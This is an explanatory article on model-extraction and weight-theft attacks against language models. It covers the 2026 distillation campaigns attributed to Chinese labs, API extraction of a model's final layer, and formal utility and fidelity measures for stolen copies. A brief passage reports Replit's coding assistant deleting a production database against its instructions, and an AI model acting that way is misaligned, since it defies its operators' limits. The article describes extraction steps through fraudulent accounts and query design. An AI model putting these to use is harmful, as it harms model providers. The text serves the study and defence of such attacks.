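# Measuring the utility of a model copied by a model-stealing attack

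## What a model-stealing attack takes

A model-stealing attack is an attempt to get a working copy of someone else's machine-learning model. Security researchers call the model under attack the victim, and they call the copy an extracted model, surrogate, substitute, or student. In an extraction attack, the attacker queries the victim and trains another model on the answers. In weight theft, the attacker breaks in and takes the file that contains the victim itself. The campaigns that made news in 2026 were extraction attacks, which, unlike weight theft, leave the quality of the copy in doubt from the start.

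### How providers sell access

Training a large language model produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access to the models instead. A customer opens an account, accepts the terms of service and sends text, called a prompt, through a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests. The provider's machines run the model and send back its response. API customers usually pay by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A prompt and its response make up one exchange, and most of the figures from 2026 are counts of exchanges.

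Customers don't get access to the model's weights, and providers also withhold some of its text. Many models write a step-by-step reasoning trace before the final answer, and the provider may show only a summary of it. A provider can restrict access to the model with prices, usage limits, identity checks and bans, but it has to show customers the answers because those are what it sells.

### Extraction in four steps

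Suppose a company wants its mediocre language model to write better code. It first chooses inputs to send to the victim model, in this case programming problems that resemble the work the finished model should do. The copy will learn mainly what these inputs cover. Each query costs money and gives the victim's provider another chance to notice the attack, so the company can make only a limited number of queries, called its query budget.

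Next the company sends the problems to the victim and stores each response with its prompt. If the victim is a commercial model, getting access can be the hard part. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, and according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), labs there go through resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. Some buyers get the victim's responses from data vendors instead of querying it themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese firm SenseTime bought transcripts this way, and that they came from intermediaries that gave people access to Claude, then logged and sold their conversations.

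Then comes training. The company shows its own model each stored prompt and adjusts the weights so that the victim's response becomes more probable. With n stored pairs, each a prompt xᵢ and a response yᵢ, training looks for weights θ that make

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

small, where p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the company's model gives to the victim's response. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is right. The victim's mistakes go into the copy along with everything else unless the attacker filters them out first. Other recipes use the victim as a marker of work. DeepSeek, by Anthropic's account, had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and such grades can steer reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade.

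Last, the company tests the copy on problems that it kept out of the training set. If the score is too low, it collects more data, perhaps on the kinds of problem the copy got wrong, or from a better victim. An attacker can change victims quickly. According to the February report, when Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese lab MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

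These attacks don't require rare skill. *Model Extraction*, a short entry from the American research institute RAND, rates the difficulty as low to moderate when the provider has no access controls or query limits, and higher for models with complex outputs. In its example, an attacker collects thousands of input-output pairs, while the campaigns of 2026 involved millions.

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it is an ordinary technique. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. The loss function above is the same with or without permission, so an outsider who could see only the training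 run could not tell an attack from a licensed project. Much of the political quarrel described below comes from this difficulty.

### Taking the weights instead

Weight theft skips all four steps. The thief gets the model's parameters by intrusion or with an insider's help, so the copy is identical to the original and does every task equally well, at least until the thief alters it. There is no training run that could go badly. The thief needs hardware that can run the model, and doesn't get any filters or monitoring that the provider runs around it.

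Stealing a model's weights and extracting a model through its outputs also call for different defences. Protecting a weights file is a conventional security problem, and Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* treats it as one, under the heading of cybersecurity at AI labs. Extraction uses the access that a provider gives its users. In the campaign against OpenAI's models, the operators sent prompts and kept the responses. OpenAI said they had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored user conversations.

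### Two reasons to want a copy

Most attackers in the news want to use or sell the copy, so they judge success by whether it does good work. The other motive is reconnaissance. As RAND points out, an attacker can safely look for weaknesses in a stolen model before attacking the original. The attacker can probe a private copy as much as they like without paying the provider or alerting it.

These two attackers would judge the same copy differently. Suppose the victim model reads invoices and wrongly marks a certain kind of forged invoice as genuine. A thief who plans to sell an invoice reader would prefer a copy that gets those cases right. That copy would be useless to someone planning to slip forged invoices past the victim, who needs to study the mistake. Reconnaissance therefore requires high fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same output as the victim, right or wrong. The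 copy may need to match the victim only on the invoices in question, though nobody would buy a copy that failed on everything else. Measuring a copy's usefulness on ordinary work therefore shows how well a theft succeeded, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the copy is as a practice target.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of theft, saying they had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. The labs were after coding, the use of software tools and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a many-step task by itself. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, tips from other companies. Its report describes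 this evidence but doesn't include it.

The US government made the same accusation. In a memorandum of 23 April, quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the White House science office described deliberate, industrial-scale activity by foreign entities "principally based in China". After American claims in July that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model relied on stolen intellectual property, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

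By September, Anthropic's counts were much higher. In its new report, the company said it had disrupted further attacks from seven labs in China, and it gave figures for five of them.

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
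| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The periods differ too much for the September column to be used to rank the labs. Even so, Alibaba's figure alone is more than nine times the February total.

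On 8 September, three American agencies also accused Chinese companies of distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege that these companies took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that they run quality checks to catch countermeasures. Their boldest claim is that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory supports this with lists of models and skills, but the dates in at least one list are inconsistent with the models' release dates. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024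 and mid-2025, though neither was on sale before August 2025.

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Chen and Li (2026) reported the Commerce Ministry's response in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and said distillation is a neutral technique used around the world, including by American companies. It also said China will retaliate if Washington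 uses the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese firms.

The ministry is right about the technique, and the advisory itself calls distillation legitimate and useful. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts and evasion of restrictions, which is what the accusers object to. The accusers, however, sell competing products or speak for a government in a trade dispute, and outsiders can't check most of their allegations.

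OpenAI's report of 30 September has the same weakness. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit an extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the operation down, the count of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The July 24 and 25 traffic averages four prompts per user over two days, fewer than many ordinary customers send in an hour, so a limit on each account would have caught nothing. The operation targeted the models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity and left open whether all of it was related. It cited no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and printed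 no reply.

The latest figures are about defence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), reports more specifically that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before. The two ranges are equivalent, but "reasoning tokens" is narrower than "data", and a distiller who loses the reasoning may still collect final answers. OpenAI said in November that it bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

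All of these numbers measure traffic, data or accounts. The number of exchanges is only a rough measure of how much training data an attacker collected. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of some 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up text it had already harvested, and that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over another ten days and saved at least some of the results. The value of the data also doesn't rise in proportion to its volume. In the same report, Anthropic says that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, an attacker who loses nine tenths of the data might lose most of the benefit or very little of it, depending on how much of the data was surplus. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, calls the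 benefits "very jagged", with quick gains most likely in skills for which a lab lacks a full training pipeline of its own.

OpenAI's November report includes an experiment on training with exact reasoning traces, but the student model was OpenAI's own. Anthropic's February report gives a count of 16 million exchanges but no score for any model that DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax trained on them.

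## Utility as an expected score on benign tasks

To score a copy, a tester runs it on some tasks and grades what comes out. The copy's utility is the average grade it would get if the tester could go on for ever. In symbols,

U(f; D, s) = E_{(x, y) ~ D} [ s(f(x), y) ]

where f is the model, D is the distribution of tasks and s is the scoring function. Each draw from D gives a task x and a reference y, usually the right answer. The model turns x into an output f(x). The scoring function compares that output with y and returns a number, and E averages the numbers over all tasks, counting each task as often as D produces it. Language models may answer the same prompt differently on each run, and then the average also covers the possible answers.

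The reference answer y must come from a source other than the victim. Unlike yᵢ in the training loss, y is a good answer to the task, regardless of who gives it. Using the victim's answers as y measures fidelity instead, though some papers define an attacker's utility that way.

### The model and its settings

The f in the formula includes the model's weights, the instructions that its operator puts before the user's prompt, the tools it can call, and its decoding settings, since all of these affect what it writes. The decoding settings govern how the model picks each token from the probabilities it has computed. One of them, the temperature, controls how often the model picks a less probable token. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable one.

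Temperature can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this with a true-or-false test. Suppose the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions, from 1/3 to 1. At temperature 1, the model answers according to these probabilities, so its expected score is their average, about 67 percent. At temperature 0, it always gives the more probable answer, which is right on 75 percent of the questions.

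Access to tools matters at least as much. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide to automated testing, open for comment. According to the trade site Executive Gov, the draft treats internet access during a test as a particularly consequential choice, because a model may look up the answers, and warns that higher reasoning effort can inflate scores. A utility score therefore describes a model in a particular setup. An attacker who tests the copy with a search engine and the victim without one will learn little about how well the copying worked.

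### Tasks, references and scores

D specifies which tasks occur and how often. For a coding assistant, it might be 60 percent bug fixes, 30 percent new functions and 10 percent questions about libraries. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) also takes an expectation over a distribution of typical downstream uses, but it averages a loss, whereas U averages a score, so lower values are better in that paper.

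For an arithmetic problem, y is a number. For a programming problem, it may be a set of tests that the code has to pass. For an agentic task, it may be a simulated computer, which the grader inspects afterwards to see what the model changed.

The simplest scoring function gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so utility becomes

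U = Pr_{(x, y) ~ D} [ f(x) is right ]

This is plain accuracy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, give the same formula for classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and call maximising it "task accuracy extraction". They consider this the easiest goal for an extraction attacker, because the copy doesn't need to reproduce the victim's mistakes. The formula for U also works with scoring functions that give partial credit or penalise some errors more than others.

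### Relative utility

A score of 80 percent could be excellent on a hard test and poor on an easy one. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure of success, and they point out that it means something only if the paper also gives the victim's accuracy. Relative utility puts the two together:

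R = U(copy; D, s) / U(victim; D, s)

The tasks and the scoring function must be the same in both halves of the fraction.

In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) show how much relative utility, R, can vary with the copy's starting weights. Their victim model sorted photographs into the categories of Caltech256, a public collection, and got 78.4 percent right. A copy trained with 10,000 queries scored 78.1 percent, an R of 0.996, but it had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger public collection. When they repeated the attack from random weights, with the same design and number of queries, the copy scored 20.1 percent and R fell to 0.26, so most of what made the first copy useful was already public before the attack.

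Copies of commercial systems have also had high ratios. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) reports a BLEU score of 32.9 for Bing's English-to-German translator and 32.4 for the copy, an R of 0.98. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. It fits the definition of U only loosely, because testers usually compute it over a whole set of translations at once instead of averaging it sentence by sentence.

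The ratio R is also hard to interpret when a model with no ability scores above zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing earns 25 percent on average. If the victim scores 90 percent, a copy that has learned nothing still has a relative utility of about 0.28. Reporting the victim's and the copy's scores along with R avoids most of this confusion.

### What counts as benign

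"Benign" describes the task, not the person running the copy, so a stolen model that tidies a spreadsheet for a thief is doing a benign task. The task distribution should cover the requests ordinary users send for legitimate purposes, including those that contain typos, are vague or are too hard for any current model. Some users write "cancel my subscription" and others write "end my plan", and a copy that understands only one of these should lose marks.

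D excludes fingerprint queries. An owner plants a fingerprint so that the model and its copies give a particular response to a secret query. If the tester counted that response as correct, a copy would score higher for revealing that it was stolen. These queries would have almost no weight anyway, because ordinary users don't send them.

The score also excludes adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to make a model fail, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added. These inputs matter to an attacker who wants the copy for reconnaissance. Oliynyk and colleagues list a separate measure for them, transferability, which tests whether inputs designed to fool the copy also fool the victim.

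The third exclusion is harmful requests, because nobody can grade them neutrally. When a user asks for help with a poison, a provider would mark a refusal as right and a poisoner would mark it as wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish compliance with harmful requests from the consequences of failing at legitimate tasks.

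*Model Privacy* (2025) also uses the idea of a "benign user", but to measure how much a defence degrades the service for the provider's honest customers, not how useful the copy is. It averages the difference between the answer the victim would have given and the answer returned under the defence, using a loss function that reflects the user's interests.

Finding a bug in a program is a harder case. A developer could paste in a function and ask what is wrong with it, but so could an intruder who took the same function from someone else's software. The task x, the reference y (the faulty line) and the copy's score would be the same for both. The formula has no term for the user's intentions, so whether to count the task as benign has to be decided when choosing D.

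One workable rule is to weight each task by how common it would be if every user with a harmful purpose left. Bug-finding keeps nearly all its weight because developers ask for it all day. Requests for a working exploit, meaning code that uses a bug to break in, keep a little because security teams attack their own systems to test them. Requests for help with poisoning someone keep almost none. People will still disagree about the intermediate cases, so a tester can report utility with and without them. If security tasks make up a tenth of D and the copy scores 50 percent on them and 80 percent on everything else, its utility is 77 percent with them and 80 percent without.

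This rule counts a skill that intruders also want toward the copy's utility, so high utility on benign tasks is no evidence that a copy is harmless.

### Estimating utility from a finite test

Nobody can run a copy on every task in D. The tester draws n tasks and takes the average:

Û = (1/n) Σᵢ s(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Machine-learning theory also distinguishes the true average loss from the measured one. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call these the expected risk and the empirical risk in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.

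Another draw of n tasks would give a slightly different Û. The standard error says how different it is likely to be. In general it is the square root of Var(s)/n, where Var(s) is the variance of the scores, and for scores of 0 and 1 it simplifies to

SE = √( Û(1 − Û) / n )

Suppose the victim gets 900 out of 1,000 tasks right and the copy gets 800. Relative utility is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. The standard error of the copy's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.5 to 82.5 percent. The victim's standard error is a little under one percentage point.

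The standard error of the ratio R depends on whether the two models took the same test. If each had its own 1,000 tasks, it would be about 0.017. If both took the same 1,000 tasks, and the copy was right on 780 of the 900 that the victim got right and on 20 of the 100 that it got wrong, the standard error would drop to about 0.012 without giving either model more tasks. It drops because the two scores tend to rise and fall together, since an unusually easy batch of tasks would help both models.

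Miller recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models in general, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much it helps on HumanEval, a popular set of 164 programming problems. If two models each attempt every problem once and score around 50 percent, an unpaired comparison can detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Pairing the models and averaging many attempts per problem lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. A tester who did neither could easily mistake a copy that is eight points worse than its victim for one that matches it.

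Averaging several attempts at each question reduces the noise from the model answering differently each time, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In an illustration by Miller, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and more attempts can bring the total reduction to at most two thirds.

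The simple formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For Anthropic models on DROP, Miller got an error of 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages and 0.44 when he didn't.

None of these errors account for a test that misrepresents D. NIST's *New Report*, which announced a separate publication on the statistics of testing, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, the score on the wider population of similar questions. U is a generalised accuracy when s is 0 or 1. If an attacker happened to send the test questions to the victim during the theft and trained the copy on the answers, the copy could have a high benchmark accuracy but a much lower utility. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore tell researchers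 to check the attacker's data for overlap with the victim's training and test sets.

### Copies that strain the definition

The definition allows R to exceed 1. Jagielski and colleagues describe the aim of accuracy extraction as matching or exceeding the victim, and some students do outperform their teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on feedback from a 30-billion-parameter model. The student averaged 76.11 percent on six sets of mathematics problems and the teacher averaged 73.82 percent, so R was 1.03.

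The training method helps explain how the student could beat its teacher at mathematics. The student writes its own solutions, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in them. These probabilities determine only which of the student's existing tendencies to reinforce. The strength of the reinforcement depends on how far the student has already moved from its own earlier, less trained version. The student therefore builds on its own training, with no pressure to copy the teacher's style. This was open distillation, with full access to the teacher's probabilities, which a commercial API may not provide. The result also covers only mathematics, and the same student could easily be worse than its teacher at everything else.

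A smaller student in the same experiments, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 53.14 percent after training against the same teacher, an R of 0.72. Before the teacher gave it any feedback, it had already scored 25.02 percent, or 0.34 of the teacher's score. Relative utility combines what a copy learned from its victim with what it already knew, so measuring the gain from a theft also requires comparing the copy with what the attacker could have had without the theft.

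A thief who steals a weight file but can't afford the machines to run it can't get a single answer from the model. RAND calls such weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation, and R would seem to be exactly 1 because the file contains the victim. But f should be treated as a model in a particular setup. In this thief's setup, f(x) never arrives, so every task scores 0 and U is 0. Someone with a data centre could buy the file and get the victim's full utility from it. The thief might also compress the weights to fit cheaper machines and get a utility somewhere in between. A utility figure for stolen weights should therefore state the hardware and the budget per task, and count an answer that doesn't arrive within them as a failure.

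The opposite case is a theft that was almost perfectly accurate but produced no model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of commercial language models through their APIs. A typical language model computes its next token in two stages. Most of the network converts the prompt into a list of h numbers, and the last layer, the matrix W, converts that list into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. Because l is far larger than h, the scores for different prompts share a structure, and an observer with enough of them can calculate both h and W.

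For under 20 dollars, the researchers extracted the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The recovered weights were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from an unknown linear transformation that can't be determined from outputs alone. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered h, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, but did not extract the layer. They estimated that extracting it would have cost about 2,000 dollars for one version and 8,000 for the other. OpenAI, which had given permission for the test, confirmed the sizes. Both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs afterwards.

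The stolen layer can't answer a prompt, because its input is the h numbers produced by the rest of the network, which the attack didn't copy. So there is no f(x) to grade, and the utility is 0 on any D. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. The theft did have some value, because h is a clue to a model's total size, which companies keep secret, but U doesn't measure that value. The share of the weights that an attacker recovers doesn't predict U either. Zhang and colleagues made their best copy without directly recovering any of the victim's weights, and it did 99.6 percent as well as the victim.

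### What an average hides

Two copies with the same utility can differ in how consistently they succeed. If one copy always succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, both have a U of 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference with an outcome consistency score, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. The first copy scores 1 and the second 0.36. An attacker may still prefer the second copy. If the tasks come with an automatic check, as many programming tasks do, it can try again after each failure and will solve over 99 percent of the tasks within three attempts, while the first copy will still solve 80 percent.

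Real tests show milder forms of this. NIST compared two sets of problems, on reading simple tables and on logical fallacies, where a group of models averaged about 83 percent. The models' results on the table problems varied less between runs of the same question than on the fallacy problems, but more between questions.

An average score also weights all failures equally unless the scoring function distinguishes between them. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. A pass-or-fail test would count this the same as a badly formatted answer. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the severity of failures in agentic AI is commonly heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

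A scoring function can include a heavy penalty for catastrophes, but a finite test may still miss them. Suppose a copy wipes the user's files once in every 1,000 tasks, and the tester subtracts 1,000 points for each wipe on a scale where a right answer earns 1. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of containing no wipes. The standard error of the average score is about 1 point, as large as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, so the tester can't distinguish a good copy from a disastrous one. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare and very bad cases, and they treat safety as a hard constraint.

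U also averages over users, who may get very different results from the copy. If nine tenths of the tasks in D come from English-speaking programmers, for whom the copy succeeds 85 percent of the time, and one tenth from Danish accountants, for whom it succeeds 35 percent of the time, U is 0.80. An accountant who bought the copy because of that score would find that it failed on most of their work.

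## Usefulness and resemblance to the victim

A copy that corrects its victim's mistakes is more useful but resembles the victim less. Jagielski and colleagues therefore classify extraction attacks by what the attacker wants the copy to match. In the goals below, f is the copy and v is the victim.

| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | maximise Pr_{(x, y) ~ D} [ f(x) = y ] |
| Fidelity | maximise Pr_{x ~ D′} [ f(x) = v(x) ] |
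| Functional equivalence | f(x) = v(x) for every possible input x |

Task accuracy is the utility U when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Fidelity compares the copy's outputs with the victim's and does not depend on the correct answer y, so a perfect copy of a useless model has a fidelity of 1. Fidelity can also be measured on a distribution D′ that differs from D, for example one that includes the adversarial inputs D leaves out.

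A functionally equivalent copy has perfect fidelity on any distribution, but it need not have the victim's weights. In a common kind of neural network, doubling the numbers that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output unchanged, so many different weight files behave identically. Nobody can identify the victim's file from outputs alone, so an attacker who wants the victim's exact weights has to steal them directly.

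Jagielski and Papernot's *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020) illustrates the conflict between accuracy and fidelity with a drawing. The victim divides two kinds of points with a line that leaves four points on the wrong side. A copy whose line runs slightly differently but misplaces the same four points has perfect fidelity on the points shown. Another copy puts every point on the correct side, so it has perfect accuracy but disagrees with the victim on those four. If the victim made no mistakes, accuracy and fidelity would coincide.

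### How far one score limits the other

Suppose the victim's accuracy is a, the copy's is b, and the fidelity is F, all on the same tasks. The accuracies can differ only because of tasks on which the models disagree. Let L be the share of tasks that the victim gets right and the copy gets wrong, and G the share that the copy gets right and the victim gets wrong. Then

b = a − L + G, with L + G ≤ 1 − F

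and so

a − (1 − F) ≤ b ≤ a + (1 − F)

If a victim is 90 percent accurate and a copy agrees with it on 95 percent of tasks, the copy's accuracy is between 85 and 95 percent. It is 85 percent if the victim is right on every task where they disagree, and 95 percent if the copy is right on all of those tasks. *Multiclass learning with margin* (2022) proves the general rule for classifiers that two models' error rates differ by at most the share of inputs on which their outputs differ.

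Fidelity, or how often the copy agrees with the victim, can vary even when both models' accuracies are known. When each task has a single right answer, two models that are each 90 percent accurate can agree on as few as 80 percent of tasks, if they fail on entirely separate ones, or on all of them, if they make identical mistakes. In general, if the accuracies are a and b, the minimum agreement is a + b − 1. This minimum doesn't apply to programming and other work where two different outputs can both be right.

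If the two models were each right on 90 percent of tasks and their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81 percent and both wrong on 1 percent. They would therefore agree on 81 to 82 percent of tasks, depending on how often their wrong answers matched. A rival company that had never queried the victim could build a model with that much fidelity, so a fidelity of 82 percent doesn't show that an attack worked unless the tester also knows how accurate the two models are.

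Fidelity and the copy's accuracy can differ by at most 1 − a, the victim's error rate, because they can diverge only on tasks the victim gets wrong. Agreement with a victim that is 99 percent accurate therefore estimates the copy's accuracy to within one percentage point, but if the victim is 60 percent accurate, the estimate could be off by as much as 40 percentage points.

In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the two scores diverged as the copies improved. The victim classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a public collection with ten categories, with 95.75 percent accuracy. Some copies learned only from the photographs that the attacker had sent to the victim, and others also learned from photographs that the attacker had not sent. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

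| Queries | Also used unsent photographs | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Accuracy below victim's (points) | Disagreement with victim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | no | 53.35 | 53.61 | 42.40 | 46.39 |
| 4,000 | no | 86.51 | 87.37 | 9.24 | 12.63 |
| 250 | yes | 87.98 | 88.79 | 7.77 | 11.21 |
| 4,000 | yes | 93.29 | 93.99 | 2.46 | 6.01 |

The worst copy's loss of accuracy is about nine tenths of its disagreement with the victim, so nearly every disagreement was a new mistake. For the best copy, the fraction is about four tenths. On a dataset of house numbers, the best copy disagreed with its victim on 2.39 percent of images but was only 0.29 percentage points less accurate. Either accuracy or fidelity is therefore adequate for judging a poor copy, but fidelity is a weak indicator of how much less useful a good copy is than its victim.

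Fidelity is also slightly higher than accuracy in every row. The difference is the share of tasks where the copy repeats the victim's mistake minus the share where it corrects one, so all four copies repeated more of the victim's mistakes than they corrected.

### Why exact equivalence is out of reach in the worst case

An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy has to match the victim even on inputs that nobody would send. Jagielski and colleagues prove that this can take an infeasible number of queries. They construct small networks, with two layers and a width of 3k, that return zero on all but a fraction of at most 1/pᵏ of inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. An attacker may need on the order of pᵏ queries to find the exceptions. A pixel commonly has 256 possible values, so with k = 10 the attacker needs about 10²⁴ queries, which would take tens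 of millions of years at a billion queries a second.

Jagielski and colleagues also show that deciding whether two given networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, even with both sets of weights. They take a third result from earlier work, which shows that a broad class of training methods, including the usual ones, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth to faithfully copy a deep network with random weights.

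These are worst cases, and real networks may be easier to copy. The same researchers calculated the weights of two-layer networks from very precise numerical outputs instead of training a copy, but commercial models have many more layers.

They also measured how much fidelity ordinary training loses to chance. They trained models repeatedly on the same labelled pictures of clothing, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The models were about 90 percent accurate and agreed with one another on 93.4 percent of ordinary test pictures, 67.1 percent of pictures altered to fool the victim, and 60.2 percent of random noise inputs. Holding both the starting weights and the order constant raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7 percent, because graphics processors don't perform the calculations identically each time.

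So even an attacker with the victim's entire training recipe couldn't train an exact copy of this classifier. The limit of roughly 93 percent is specific to this task and training method, since the house-number copies reached 97.6 percent.

The low agreement on unusual inputs is a reason not to infer equivalence from an ordinary test. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit the explanations some models give for their outputs, makes the same point about decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions. Ordinary test data may never reach some branches. For claims of full functional recovery, the review recommends measuring fidelity on both test data and inputs drawn uniformly from all possible inputs. This is stricter, but a uniform sample of a million inputs would still almost certainly miss the exceptions in Jagielski and colleagues' networks.

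### Resemblance between written answers

Two language models almost never write the same 300-word answer, so counting identical outputs would give nearly every copy a fidelity of zero. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) calls exact matching impractical for such models and suggests comparing perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. Other researchers score how similar two answers are.

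*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning and context. In the paper's version, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. The victim was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and each copy started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and was trained using at most 1,000 queries. One attack trained the copy on the victim's complete responses, while another, Model Leeching, kept only the answer parsed from each response.

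The two copies had almost the same average accuracy on six sets of questions, 61.10 percent for the one trained on complete responses and 61.05 percent for the Model Leeching copy, which was trained only on bare answers. The Model Leeching copy did not learn to write like the victim, however. Its fidelity score was 0.073, compared with 0.337 for the other copy.

This comparison has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues measured fidelity on a separate set of open-ended prompts, so the fidelity and accuracy scores come from different tasks. Both copies also started from the same capable model, which may largely explain why they were equally accurate.

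A copy can also resemble the victim without being useful. Oliynyk and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained open language models on ChatGPT's answers. The copies picked up ChatGPT's style but remained far behind it in factual accuracy, so a reader who judged them by tone would have overrated them.

### When "utility" means agreement

Some papers use the word utility for resemblance. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, define the adversary's utility as

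A = 1 − (1/K) E_{x ~ Q} [ ℓ(f(x), v(x)) ]

where ℓ measures the difference between the copy's output and the victim's, K is the largest value that ℓ can take, and Q is a distribution of test inputs. If ℓ is 0 for the same answer and 1 for a different one, A is simply fidelity.

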